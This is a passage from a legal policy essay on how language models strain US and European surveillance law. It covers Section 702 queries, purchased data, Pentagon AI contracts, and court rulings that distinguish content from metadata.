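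Such a promise should not reassure them much, because they cannot know whether a model will flag a message, rightly or by mistake, and pass it to a human reviewer. Only people who trusted both the model's accuracy and the agency's restraint would have good reason to write as freely as before.

When surveillance inhibits people from speaking, American law gives that harm little weight. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over the army's monitoring of political activity because the plaintiffs complained only that its existence inhibited them, and had not shown any specific harm or threat of it. The exposure theory also gives this inhibition little weight, because a sentence that someone holds back is never exposed.

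Posner and the surveillance court both argue that machine sorting spares people from human readers. It does if analysts would otherwise have read every message and now read only the few a computer picks out. But no agency has ever had enough analysts to read a whole city's email. Most of it used to go unexamined, so having a model read it all is a large increase in scrutiny.

### Does *Chatrie* change the answer?

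Justice Kagan's principle in *Chatrie*, that the legality of a search cannot depend on what it turns up, may not defeat the claim that a scan is harmless if it flags nothing. In her example, an officer opens a front door a crack and sees the hall. A defender of the exposure theory would say that when a machine scans and reports nothing, no person has seen anything.

Her principle does count against a version of the theory that depends only on the output. Police who scan a million people's messages and get no matches cannot afterwards say that they searched nobody, since they did not know when they started that there would be no matches. Kerr's version is consistent with her principle, because an agency chooses its filter beforehand. So are the dog-sniff cases, read narrowly, since they depend on what the dog could have revealed, not on what it found.

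Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion is much harder to reconcile with the theory. He counted Google's compelled review of Chatrie's data as a search in itself. On that approach, running a model over a person's stored emails would be a search of their papers even if the model reported nothing. Judge Reeves reasoned similarly about the phone companies' records when he refused the tower-dump warrants in Mississippi. The majority in *Chatrie* did not have to choose between these views, because officers had themselves looked at Chatrie's records.

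## What can agencies feed to language models without a warrant?

The warrant rule for content applies when the government takes messages from a person or a provider. It does much less to limit what an agency does with messages it already holds, and it may not apply to records that a company chooses to sell. American agencies have a great deal of both and can load either into a language model without asking a judge.

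| Source | What it contains | Who approves the collection | Rule for looking up an American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Messages and calls of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans | The surveillance court approves general procedures once a year | Foreign-intelligence purpose and a recorded justification |
| Executive Order 12333 | Communications and other data gathered overseas, sometimes in bulk | The executive branch alone | Varies by agency; for the FBI, a "valid purpose" |
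| Data brokers | Locations, browsing, purchases, app use, occasionally content | The agency that buys it | Varies by agency, depending on how sensitive it judges the data to be |

### Messages collected under Section 702

The NSA chooses the targets of Section 702 collection, foreigners abroad who seem likely to have foreign intelligence. The government estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official documents by the anoni.net community. The surveillance court approves the procedures agencies use to choose targets and to minimize and query what they collect, but it does not approve each target. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reports that an analyst who cannot establish a target's nationality presumes that the person is not American.

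Agencies call the capture of Americans' messages to these targets incidental collection. Suppose the woman who phoned the clinic has a sister in Lisbon who is a target because she works for a foreign ministry. The email about Dr Osei then goes into the database, although an American wrote it at home about her own health. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. Agencies are supposed to delete irrelevant information about Americans when they discover it, but if nobody examines the email, it can stay in the database for about five years.

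Besides recording a justification, an analyst who queries the data must have a foreign-intelligence purpose and choose search terms that are not too broad. The FBI, which also investigates ordinary crime, often broke these rules. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. The digital rights group EFF (2023) described a court order that recorded violations over seven years, including searches for donors to a political campaign.

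The FBI's count of its searches for Americans then fell steeply. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, gives 119,383 for 2022, 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024. The count rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413. Critics doubt the earlier fall. Goitein (2026) testified for the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The FBI had also run unaudited searches with a filtering tool that the Justice Department later shut down.

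The problem seems to have continued. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year in an opinion that is still secret. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the court found that the FBI had been using another such tool and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the court barred tools that narrow search results to the messages of specific people in contact with foreigners. With such a tool, an analyst could query a foreign target and then pick out one American's messages without entering the American's name. If the reports are right, the court has limited the freedom its earlier rulings on automated processing gave the agencies.

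Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" and sent the details in a separate classified letter (Wyden, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May. The administration still had not done so at the end of October, when Laperruque (2026) asked why in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

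### Is a query a new search?

Section 702 does not require a warrant for a query, and courts disagree about whether the Constitution does. In September 2011 officers arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterwards that some of its evidence derived from messages it had collected under Section 702 without a warrant.

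In 2019 the Second Circuit held that the government could lawfully collect Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets. But it thought that a later query about him was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in itself. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. The judges relied partly on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search a phone that police had lawfully taken from a suspect. They also thought that the size of the Section 702 collection made queries look like general warrants, because an agency could look up an American without any reason to suspect a crime, or even to think that the database held anything about that person. They did not have enough facts to decide whether the queries about Hasbajrami were reasonable, so they sent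 the case back.

In January 2025 the trial court in Brooklyn went further, holding in *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025) that querying the data for an American presumptively requires a warrant. The foreign-intelligence exception could have excused the lack of one, but the queries took place over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting warrants would have frustrated the government's aims. Hasbajrami still lost, because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. The Second Circuit heard his second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, and had apparently not ruled by early December.

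The surveillance court disagrees. It held in 2024 that a query is not a separate Fourth Amendment event, and found the programme of collection, minimization and querying reasonable as a whole. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the result by pointing out that the FBI needs no warrant to read a suspect's tax return, which the government already lawfully holds. Lawfare, a national security law site, objects that the Brooklyn ruling stands alone.

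The tax return is a poor comparison because a taxpayer fills it in for the government, whereas the woman wrote to her sister. *Riley* is closer, because the police there also held the phone lawfully. But its reasoning depended on how much of a person's life a phone contains, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that the Section 702 data contains far less about any one American, since agencies collect it only by targeting foreigners for intelligence purposes. That argument is fair for Americans who rarely write to anyone abroad, but much weaker for immigrants, foreign correspondents and others with family or work overseas, who are the people most likely to be in the database.

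### The government's case, and the lapse

Officials call Section 702 indispensable. The government says more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary for the White House, relies on it, and credits it with helping to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. On the proposed warrant, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) says looking up an American is often the first step in assessing a threat, before anyone has probable cause.

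They also point to safeguards that Congress strengthened in 2024, when it wrote into law the FBI's approval rules for searches about Americans. Himes (2026), a fact sheet from the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, lists more than 50 reforms. A staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, describes new training, penalties for FBI query violations and a requirement that outside advisers take part in the court's annual review.

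The concert case is a reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, which the proposed warrant would still allow. The share of the daily brief does not measure what would be lost if the FBI needed a judge's approval to look up Americans. ODNI's point about timing is more relevant, because a warrant requirement with no emergency exception could delay the first check on a real threat. The reforms may have curbed ordinary searches by name, but if the reports about the March opinion are right, agencies found other ways to reach Americans' messages after the reforms took effect.

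Congress let the law lapse anyway on 12 June 2026, the day after the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Just Security attributes the lapse to a dispute over an intelligence nomination and old disagreements about reform.

Collection continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders remain in force until they expire, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying them. The Brennan Center calculates that the March order lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not meet that test, because Section 702 requires only that they be likely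 sources of foreign intelligence.

In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law, and its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are among those pushing for renewal before the new Congress takes office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Baratta (2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*) expects the incoming Democratic majority to demand changes. Demand Progress announced a letter from 27 groups asking leaders to keep the renewal out of the bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled the question.

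### Bulk collection abroad

Agencies would still collect content without warrants if Section 702 disappeared. Shortly before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the ground rules for American intelligence and already covers much of what agencies do overseas. No court supervises the collection it permits.

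Section 702 collection starts from a particular person's phone number or email address, but under the executive order, agencies may collect without any target "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations". Just Security describes an NSA programme called SOMALGET, which recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days. The CIA has run bulk programmes that swept up Americans' financial records. Most of what outsiders know about such programmes comes from the Snowden documents and from details that a few senators have extracted from the government. Just Security infers from the breadth of the power that the volume of data almost certainly dwarfs that of Section 702, but the government publishes no figures.

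Cheap machine reading would make the most difference for a store of recorded calls like SOMALGET. The Bahamas has about 400,000 people. If agencies recorded ten minutes of calls a day for each of them, they would collect 4 million minutes, or about 600 million words. Transcribing the calls at OpenAI's lowest price of $0.003 a minute would cost $12,000 a day, and having GPT-6 Luna read the text would cost another $80.

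The order gives Americans some protection. Before agencies aim intrusive surveillance at an American abroad, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the person is a foreign power or an agent of one, and the agencies must use the least intrusive means available. These rules are much less help to an American who merely appears in data collected in bulk. The FBI must follow detailed rules approved by the surveillance court when it queries Section 702 data, but to query data collected under the executive order, it needs only a "valid purpose" and general compliance with the law.

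### Data for sale

Agencies can also buy data without using any surveillance power. Apps record where people go, websites record what they read, and brokers combine and sell the results. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports of military purchases. In 2020 *Motherboard* reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The *New York Times* reported the next year that the Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The database includes some people's browsing histories and the contents of some communications.

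The government argues that *Carpenter* applies only when officials force a company to hand over records. A broker sells willingly, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict what private companies choose to do with their data. The police used legal compulsion in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, so the Supreme Court has never had to consider a willing seller. Officials can also argue that a record any advertiser may buy is hardly private.

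But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect the expectations of the phone's owner, whatever the company wants. *Carpenter* described the search as the government's "acquisition" of the records, and a purchase is also an acquisition. *Chatrie* adds that people do not give up their privacy just by using an app. Someone who installs a prayer app shares her location to get the right prayer times, and few users would expect the app to pass that data to a military command. The argument that anyone can buy the data is also circular, since it would let brokers abolish people's privacy by selling enough data.

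For location data the counterargument seems stronger, because otherwise the government could avoid both rulings by buying the data. It is weaker for shopping records, which the police may be able to demand without a warrant anyway. Under Justice Gorsuch's property approach, if the records belong to the user, a company cannot sell them without her permission, but many apps obtain that permission through terms that few people read.

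For now, agencies mostly set their own limits. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data, but it does not name location data as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which controls to apply. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to use AI consistently with privacy law, but gives no details.

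### What a model does to the safeguards

Evidence that agencies run language models on these stores is mostly indirect. The Pentagon has deals to use commercial models on its classified networks, and the surveillance court has approved automated tools that may resemble a search engine with a language model. Just Security says that any analysis the court has made of AI remains classified. Its account of how models would strain minimization is therefore largely a prediction, better supported for some rules than for others.

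The prediction about retention has the least evidence. Agencies should delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, but they may keep it longer if a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence need. That exception used to require an analyst to read the message and explain its value. A model could write such explanations for millions of messages, leaving an official to approve them. If it produced 10,000 in a day, an official reviewing them for eight hours would have less than three seconds for each. No public record shows that this has happened. If agencies asked it to, the same model could also find irrelevant messages about Americans and mark them for early deletion, and the surveillance court has accepted that automated processing may sometimes improve privacy.

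When an intelligence report mentions an American, the agency usually masks the name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader needs it and records the decision. A model that reads several reports together may work out who USP1 is without anyone making a request. Experiments provide some support for this. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on redacted interviews appeared to identify some of the scientists interviewed. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on intelligence reports, which may reveal more or less than interviews do. The model's guess could also be wrong, and an official who acted on it would leave no record that anyone had tried to unmask the person.

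The best-documented strain is on query logs. The rules on searching for Americans apply when somebody enters a term that identifies one, such as a name or an email address. If an analyst asks a model who is organising a protest, the answer can identify an American whom the analyst never named. The filtering tools, which are much simpler software, appear to have exploited the same weakness.

Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, warns in its post *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) that agents could type prompts without recording or justifying them. That probably overstates the gap in the law, because a prompt that returns messages seems to fit the statute's definition of a query, so the analyst would still need a purpose and a justification. But the search might not count as one *about an American*, in which case the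 FBI's extra approval rules would not apply and the annual figure of 7,413 would not include it. An agency could therefore obey the rules and report fewer searches for Americans while reading more of their messages.

Language models would also make agencies' accuracy standards harder to meet. Intelligence reports must identify their sources so that a reader can check them. A model's report can meet that standard if it cites the particular messages it used, but not if its conclusions come partly from the model's training. The problem is most serious for predictions about people, because if a model flags somebody as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

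### Contract terms as a safeguard

The company that supplies the model can also set limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded $200 million contracts to companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and it soon cleared Anthropic's Claude for classified work. Anthropic's contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use".

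The surveillance dispute was mainly about bought data. According to a *New York Times* report that Restore the Fourth quotes, the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic refused, but was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, which includes the words of Americans' calls and emails. It therefore objected to a collection made up mostly of metadata and accepted one full of content, reversing the law's traditional ranking. One reason may be that a court supervises Section 702, whereas nobody outside the government supervises purchases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also applied the reasoning of the mosaic theory to purchased data, arguing that AI could combine "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life.

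On 27 February the government said it would stop contracting with Anthropic and use OpenAI instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the new agreement was based on principles including "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance". After a public backlash, OpenAI changed the deal within days. It said the new wording ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. That covers the purchases Anthropic had objected to, but the word "intentional" leaves a gap. Section 702 also forbade agencies from intentionally targeting Americans, and they still hold a vast number of Americans' messages.

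In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed, because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But Just Security points out that the Pentagon does not count its data purchases, or foreign-intelligence programmes that sweep up Americans' messages, as mass domestic surveillance. Unless a contract defines the term, a ban on mass surveillance may not prohibit anything the Pentagon already does.

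The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. As reported, the decisions do not settle whether the surveillance itself would be lawful.

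The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that an army cannot easily rely on a tool that its supplier might change or withdraw during an operation. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials, not company managers, should decide which lawful methods the government uses. But the appeals ruling makes contract terms harder to enforce. A supplier can rarely see what happens on a classified network, so it can most practically enforce a limit by building a model that refuses certain tasks, and the majority treated that kind of influence as a danger. The government can also turn to a more accommodating company, as it did in February. The people whose messages and movements are in the data have no say in the contract and would be unlikely to find out if somebody broke it.

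## How do courts outside the United States treat the two kinds of data?

Much of the data that American agencies can load into a model without a judge's approval falls outside the Fourth Amendment because courts do not regard collecting it as a search. European courts treat government collection of data about people's communications as an interference with a right, even if a company held the data first, and then ask whether the government can justify it. Metadata therefore has some protection from the start, and the dispute is over how much less protection it deserves than content.

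Two European courts set the rules. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere only under clear law, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as preventing crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg applies EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter contains a similar right to privacy and a separate right to the protection of personal data. Any limit on a Charter right must respect its "essence", a core that no purpose can justify invading.

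### Dialled numbers in Strasbourg

In 1984, five years after *Smith v. Maryland*, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Malone v. United Kingdom*. James Malone, an antique dealer suspected of handling stolen goods, complained that the police could get Post Office records of the numbers he dialled and the time and length of his calls. The government replied that the Post Office was only recording signals sent to itself, which is close to the argument that had won in *Smith*.

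The judges agreed that a telephone company may record numbers to bill its customers, and they distinguished this from listening to calls. But they held that the numbers are "an integral element in the communications made by telephone", so giving them to the police without the subscriber's consent is an interference. Britain lost because almost no law governed the practice. On this view, the company's need to know a number justifies only the company's own use of it. Justice Marshall made the same point in his dissent in *Smith*.

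The court extended this protection to email and web use in 2007. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen conclude that the court protects all metadata but normally assumes that taking metadata is less serious than taking content. The court is also much more receptive than the US Supreme Court to complaints about self-censorship. It has held that the mere existence of a law allowing secret monitoring is an interference, because the threat discourages people from communicating freely. The American plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum* lost with a similar complaint.

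### The essence of privacy

In 2006 the EU adopted a directive requiring phone and internet companies to keep metadata about all their customers for between six months and two years so that police could use it. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 Austrians challenged it, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The judges held that storing the data interfered with the right to privacy, and that police access to it was a further interference. They thought the records, "taken as a whole", could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. This reasoning resembles the mosaic theory, but the judges did not need to decide how many records must be combined before privacy is affected, because storing any of them was already an interference.

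The judges struck down the directive because it was disproportionate. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime and people whose communications were protected by professional secrecy. It did not specify which crimes were serious enough to justify access, or require a court to approve access beforehand. But the judges held that it left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because companies were not keeping the content of communications.

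*Schrems* (2015) dealt with content. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the NSA could get it. The court invalidated Safe Harbor, the arrangement that allowed such transfers. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A court that finds such a violation does not weigh the benefits of the surveillance.

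Sweden and Britain had meanwhile kept national laws on retaining metadata. In *Tele2* (2016) the court ruled that EU countries may not make companies store everyone's metadata, even to fight terrorism, and added that a profile built from metadata is "no less sensitive" than content. That is hard to reconcile with the two earlier rulings, because if the profile is as sensitive, general access to metadata should at least come close to violating the essence of the right. Romania's constitutional court had already said in 2009 that retention threatened that essence. A practical explanation is that governments will obey an absolute ban only if it is narrow, since no emergency could justify an exception.

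### A scale of data types

Several governments complained that *Tele2* had deprived them of a tool they needed. In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU responded with a detailed scale, in cases from France, Belgium and Britain. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), summarises most of it. The table adds the rule on content from *Schrems* and the court's 2024 change.

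| What the state wants | When EU law allows it |
|---|---|
| General access to the content of communications | Never |
| Companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data | During a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable; for a limited but renewable period, with independent review |
| Automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data | In the same circumstances |
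| Traffic and location data in real time | For people with a suspected link to terrorism, after independent review |
| Companies to keep traffic and location data for chosen groups or places | To fight serious crime or serious threats to public security |
| Companies to keep everyone's IP addresses | To fight serious crime; since 2024 any crime, if companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data |
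| Companies to keep customers' names and other identity data | To fight any crime, with no set time limit |

A commentary in Statewatch's *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU* argues that the national security exception turns the *Tele2* principle "into a mirage". The criticism has some merit, because a government can extend a retention order made under the exception for as long as the threat persists. France made one in October 2021 and renewed it in the following years.

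The row on automated analysis matters most for machine reading. French law let the intelligence services order companies to run software over their customers' traffic and location data to look for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. Officials could learn who a person was only after a match, and with further permission. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the analysis interfered with privacy and data protection "regardless of how that data is used subsequently". The court thus clearly rejected, for metadata, the theory that a privacy violation begins only when a person sees the data.

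The court also required the software's criteria to be specific and reliable, and required a person to re-examine every match before anyone acts against the individual. In a 2022 case about airline passenger records, it ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can explain a match. A language model whose settings stay fixed after training might avoid the ban on self-learning systems. It would have trouble meeting the other requirements, since nobody can state in advance exactly what it will treat as a sign of danger.

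### Keeping the categories apart

The 2024 change came from a dispute about a French agency that warns people who share films and music illegally. Copyright organisations collected file-sharers' IP addresses, and the agency asked internet companies for the names behind them. All the court's judges sat, which happens only in exceptionally important cases, according to *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) by the digital rights network EDRi. They allowed the agency to get names without a judge's approval, which eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes as a partial departure from the court's strict approach.

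The Court of Justice of the EU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) sets conditions for using IP addresses to identify people suspected of copyright infringement. Companies must store identity data, IP addresses, and traffic and location data in "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine the stored data into a profile. Officials may not track which sites a person visits. If somebody keeps infringing, a court or independent body must review the case before officials link the person's name to the titles of the works, and that review "cannot be entirely automated". The judges were worried that the link could reveal a good deal about the person's private life.

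This condition regulates how records are combined, whereas American courts have mostly regulated how they are obtained. A similar rule could help the woman whose shopping and driving records let software guess that she was ill. She could object to the records being combined, even if the police had obtained each one lawfully. So far, this condition covers only one narrow procedure.

EU countries may soon be able to require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, provided the companies keep each category truly separate for the whole retention period. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises an opinion of 3 September in which Advocate General Maciej Szpunar takes this view. His advice does not bind the judges. He would still strike down much of the Belgian law in question, because it does not require that separation and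 lets companies decide some of what they keep and for how long. The judges began deliberating in September.

Keeping the data separate would prevent officials from matching calls with movements, but location records reveal a lot on their own. The Swiss experiment showed that software can identify the people in them using public directories, which no retention law could keep separate from the other data. Szpunar's condition therefore seems to work for IP addresses, which reveal little without a name or a list of sites, but not for months of location data.

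### Bulk interception in stages

Snowden's documents also led to *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), about British interception of internet cables. The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's most senior panel, held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention. It described four stages. An agency intercepts messages and their metadata and keeps them for a short time. Software then applies selectors, such as email addresses. Analysts examine the selected material, and finally the agency keeps, uses and shares the results.

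The judges thought the interference grows at each stage, so the safeguards must tighten too. The interference is slight if the agency intercepts messages and immediately discards them, and greatest when the agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst reads what somebody wrote. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, in an authorisation that identifies the types of selector. Somebody in the agency must approve any selector tied to an identifiable person before anyone uses it. Independent supervisors must be able to check the whole process, and people must be able to complain afterwards. Britain's system failed partly because a government minister issued the warrants.

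The judges were not persuaded that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. An intercepted message may be encrypted or reveal nothing of interest, while metadata can show where people are, whom they know and what they read online. The judges therefore assessed both kinds of data against the same safeguards, a clear move away from *Malone*. But they accepted that the detailed rules need not be identical, which allows separate categories such as Britain's secondary data.

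A language model could fall into more than one of these stages. It could count as a selector, because it determines which messages an analyst sees, but it can also do the analyst's work of interpreting each message. If courts treated it as a selector, an agency could examine everybody's messages with the lighter safeguards of the second stage. The judgment gives courts a reason to reject this, because it treats analysis of information about a particular person as the most serious stage, apparently whether or not an analyst reads anything. A model that summarises each person's messages would then need the strictest safeguards from the beginning.

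Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak (2025) warned about this reliance on safeguards in *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law*, a paper written in 2015 and posted online a decade later. They argued that lawmakers could use *Digital Rights Ireland* as a checklist. A government with ample resources can add rules on access, storage periods and security, then claim that monitoring millions of innocent people is lawful. They also pointed to a 2008 case about Britain's interception of a radio link that carried much of Ireland's telecommunications traffic. The Strasbourg court found the British rules too vague but did not consider whether the interception was necessary. The 2021 judgment largely bears out their warning.

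### Canada and the IP address

Canada's Supreme Court has also rejected the American approach to records held by companies. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), Calgary police investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store asked its payment processor for the buyer's IP addresses, and the company voluntarily provided two. The police then got a court order for the names of the subscribers linked to those addresses.

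The Supreme Court of Canada held by five votes to four that a police request for IP addresses was a search and needed a judge's approval. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the majority, judged the addresses by what they tend to reveal once police or companies connect them with other data. An IP address can lead to a person's entire online activity, and some companies may be willing to give police the other data they need. The dissenting judges answered that an address on its own identifies only an internet provider, and that police already needed an order to get the subscriber's name.

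The majority's approach suits language models, which make such connections faster and more cheaply. It also conflicts with the American argument that an agency does not conduct a search when a company voluntarily gives or sells it data. Canada and the EU both protect metadata, but they treat IP addresses very differently. The EU's Court of Justice lets a French agency learn the name behind an address without a judge's approval, while Canadian police need approval to get the address alone.

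### Is the distinction out of date?

Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak called the distinction between content and metadata "passé", and thought metadata was at least as sensitive as content. They pointed out that metadata can show that someone has contacted a priest or Alcoholics Anonymous. But they also relied on the fact that, in 2015, metadata was easier to search automatically and cheaper to store.

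Language models have removed much of the first difference, so part of the argument for worrying more about metadata now applies to content too. That doesn't mean both need the same rules. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues (2017) again called the distinction largely passé as a measure of sensitivity in *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, a study for the European Parliament, but they advised against a single set of rules. A phone company needs call records to prepare bills. If one list of exceptions covered both kinds of data, the company could try to use the billing exception to store recorded conversations, and only the word "necessary" would stop it. Protection for content could then fall to the level of protection for metadata.

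This is a good reason to keep the distinction for companies, whose work often requires one kind of data and not the other. It is a much weaker reason for an intelligence agency, which doesn't bill customers. The study was also written when providers rarely needed to process content except to filter spam. But many email services now offer to summarise messages too.

### What the EU has legislated

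The study assessed a 2017 proposal for a new ePrivacy Regulation, which would have replaced the 2002 directive that is the EU's main law on the confidentiality of communications. The directive lets providers use metadata for transmission and billing but generally bars them from accessing content without users' permission. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the directive remains in force. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced national governments' common position on a package to simplify the rules on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the EU has also extended its temporary arrangement for scanning private messages until 2028.

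In April 2025, EDRi said it expected the Commission to propose a new data retention law in 2026. The judgment in the Belgian case will largely determine how much such a law could require, so the Commission has a reason to wait for it. Some governments have acted before the Commission, using the lower levels of the court's scale. According to *Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Chris, 2025), a report on a German technology site, the German government has drafted a law requiring internet providers to keep IP addresses for three months.

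### If models read everything

The European scale handles machine reading better than the American split between content and metadata. An American court has to decide whether a topic label or a mood score is content before it knows which rule applies. The EU Court of Justice can instead ask whether the data allows precise conclusions about someone's private life, regardless of whether a person or a program draws them. It also has a separate rule for automated analysis, which American constitutional law lacks. But the scale gives each type of data a fixed place, while models can infer more and more from each type. In 2024 the court moved IP addresses down the scale, but it has not explained when better software should move a type of data up.

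At the top of the scale, the outcome depends on the essence test. Suppose Portugal, where the woman's sister lives, required email providers to run a language model over every message and report anyone who seemed to be planning violence. Both sisters' emails would pass through the model. Under *Schrems* this looks like general access to content, which no threat can justify. The government would reply that officials have no access until the model reports somebody. That reply seems weak because the 2020 ruling treated a machine's reading of metadata as an interference, and it would be strange to exempt its reading of emails.

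*On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), a briefing by researchers at the German Bundestag, discusses whether the 2020 limits on automated analysis also rule out permanent scanning of communications for evidence of crimes such as sharing child sexual abuse material. It would make little sense if they did not, because police could then use software to read everyone's messages in search of ordinary criminals, but could analyse the times and addresses of those messages only when national security was at stake.

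The essence test would still not cover a good deal of machine reading. It applies only to *general* access, so an agency that ran a model over the messages of several hundred thousand chosen targets would probably fall outside it. In July 2020, in a second case brought by Schrems, the Luxembourg court found surveillance under Section 702 disproportionate and the legal remedies inadequate, but did not hold that the surveillance violated the essence of privacy. The court has also said that the 2002 directive does not cover a state that intercepts communications itself without requiring anything of companies. An agency tapping cables for national security would then answer mainly to its own country's courts and to Strasbourg, which accepts bulk interception with safeguards.

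The essence test is also hard to apply to derived data. Portugal might ask providers only for a label on each account, such as "angry with the government", and call the label metadata. The test would then depend on the same disputed line between content and metadata that the rest of the scale was meant to make less important. A label drawn from the words of messages is better treated as content, as under the American definition of contents.

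The essence test could also become too narrow. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union found the essence of the right to privacy intact because the authorities did not learn the content of communications. That reason would no longer hold if models could work out most of what people said from whom they called, when and for how long. But the court could not extend the test to bulk metadata without also forbidding the retention it allowed in 2020 during threats to national security.

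## What legal rules could replace the line?

Several American proposals would protect people while depending less on whether a record is metadata or content. They can be compared by whether they cover metadata, whether they cover software reading data the government already holds, whether a court or an auditor can apply them, and how much they would hinder investigators.

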